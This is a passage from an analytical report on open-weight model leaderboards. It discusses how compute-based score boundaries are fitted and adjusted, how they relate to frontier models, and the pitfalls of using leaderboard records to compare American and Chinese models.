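Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit may be higher than their boundary if the sample has too few models made with a better method. This is partly because the boundary is a quantile. If only one developer in a hundred uses a new method, its results fall within the 2% of scores allowed to lie above the boundary. Using a quantile would therefore limit the influence of a real breakthrough as much as it limits that of Benchmaxx, until other developers copied the breakthrough.

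The boundary also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. They often train a small model on more text than would give the best score for the compute, because a small model is cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that should be enough to train a model that predicts text equally well. Without such an adjustment, the boundary may understate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute, since developers were also trying to keep running costs down.

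#### Open-model boundaries and the frontier

Frontier models can improve rapidly even if the boundary for open-weight models stays the same, because companies can reach higher scores along that boundary by increasing training compute. The compute figures in the leaderboard data stop at about 10²⁵ operations, well below even the lowest hardware-based estimate for GPT-4.5. Proprietary developers may also have better methods, which would put their models above the open-weight boundary.

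Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to Epoch AI's results, which include many proprietary models. They found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, clearly rose with training compute, but they found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a set of mock competition problems. Pretraining compute therefore poorly predicts how well frontier models do in mathematics, possibly because methods such as reasoning training now matter more or because many of the scores are near the maximum.

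### American and Chinese records

Researchers can also compare American and Chinese models by the best leaderboard score each country's models had reached by a given date. Separating the models by size makes the comparison fairer, since a country with more large models would otherwise have an advantage.

If each derivative counts towards the country where its base model originated, such records compare countries' base models more than their developers. If an American hobbyist sets a record by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen, for example, the record counts as Chinese. Such cases are probably common, since Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues found in *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (2026) that American and Chinese researchers adopted Chinese-origin open models at broadly similar rates.

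Having more derivatives can give either country's models an apparent lead. Suppose an American base model has 300 derivatives and a Chinese one of the same size has 30. If all the derivatives' scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and a standard deviation of 3 points, the best American derivative will lead by about 2.5 points on average. In the data of Zhang and colleagues, Llama (American) has more derivatives than Qwen (Chinese) at 7 to 8 billion parameters and fewer at 3 billion. This could produce an apparent American lead at the larger size and a Chinese lead at the smaller one, even if the base models were equally good.

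The records also leave out many of the models that matter most for a national comparison, because the board lacked proprietary models, the largest open-weight models and most of the Chinese releases of 2025. A lead can therefore show only that one country's companies had supplied the base model for the best open-weight model of a given size on the board by a certain date, not that the country was ahead in AI.

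The records also cannot show why either country improved. Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions on chip exports encouraged Chinese developers to turn to open models. Their main evidence is activity on GitHub, where programmers share code. Around four changes in American policy, weekly copies per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the group they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American group. They assigned this activity to the two countries by the hour of day, which is a rough method. Even if they assigned it correctly, copying a project is evidence of interest in open models, not of the quality of a country's own models.

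To better compare the two countries' open-weight models, researchers could sample the same number of derivatives from each base model, compare them at equal training compute, and keep official releases separate. To compare the countries' developers as well, they would have to record who made each derivative, because the leaderboard's table identifies the maker only by account name.
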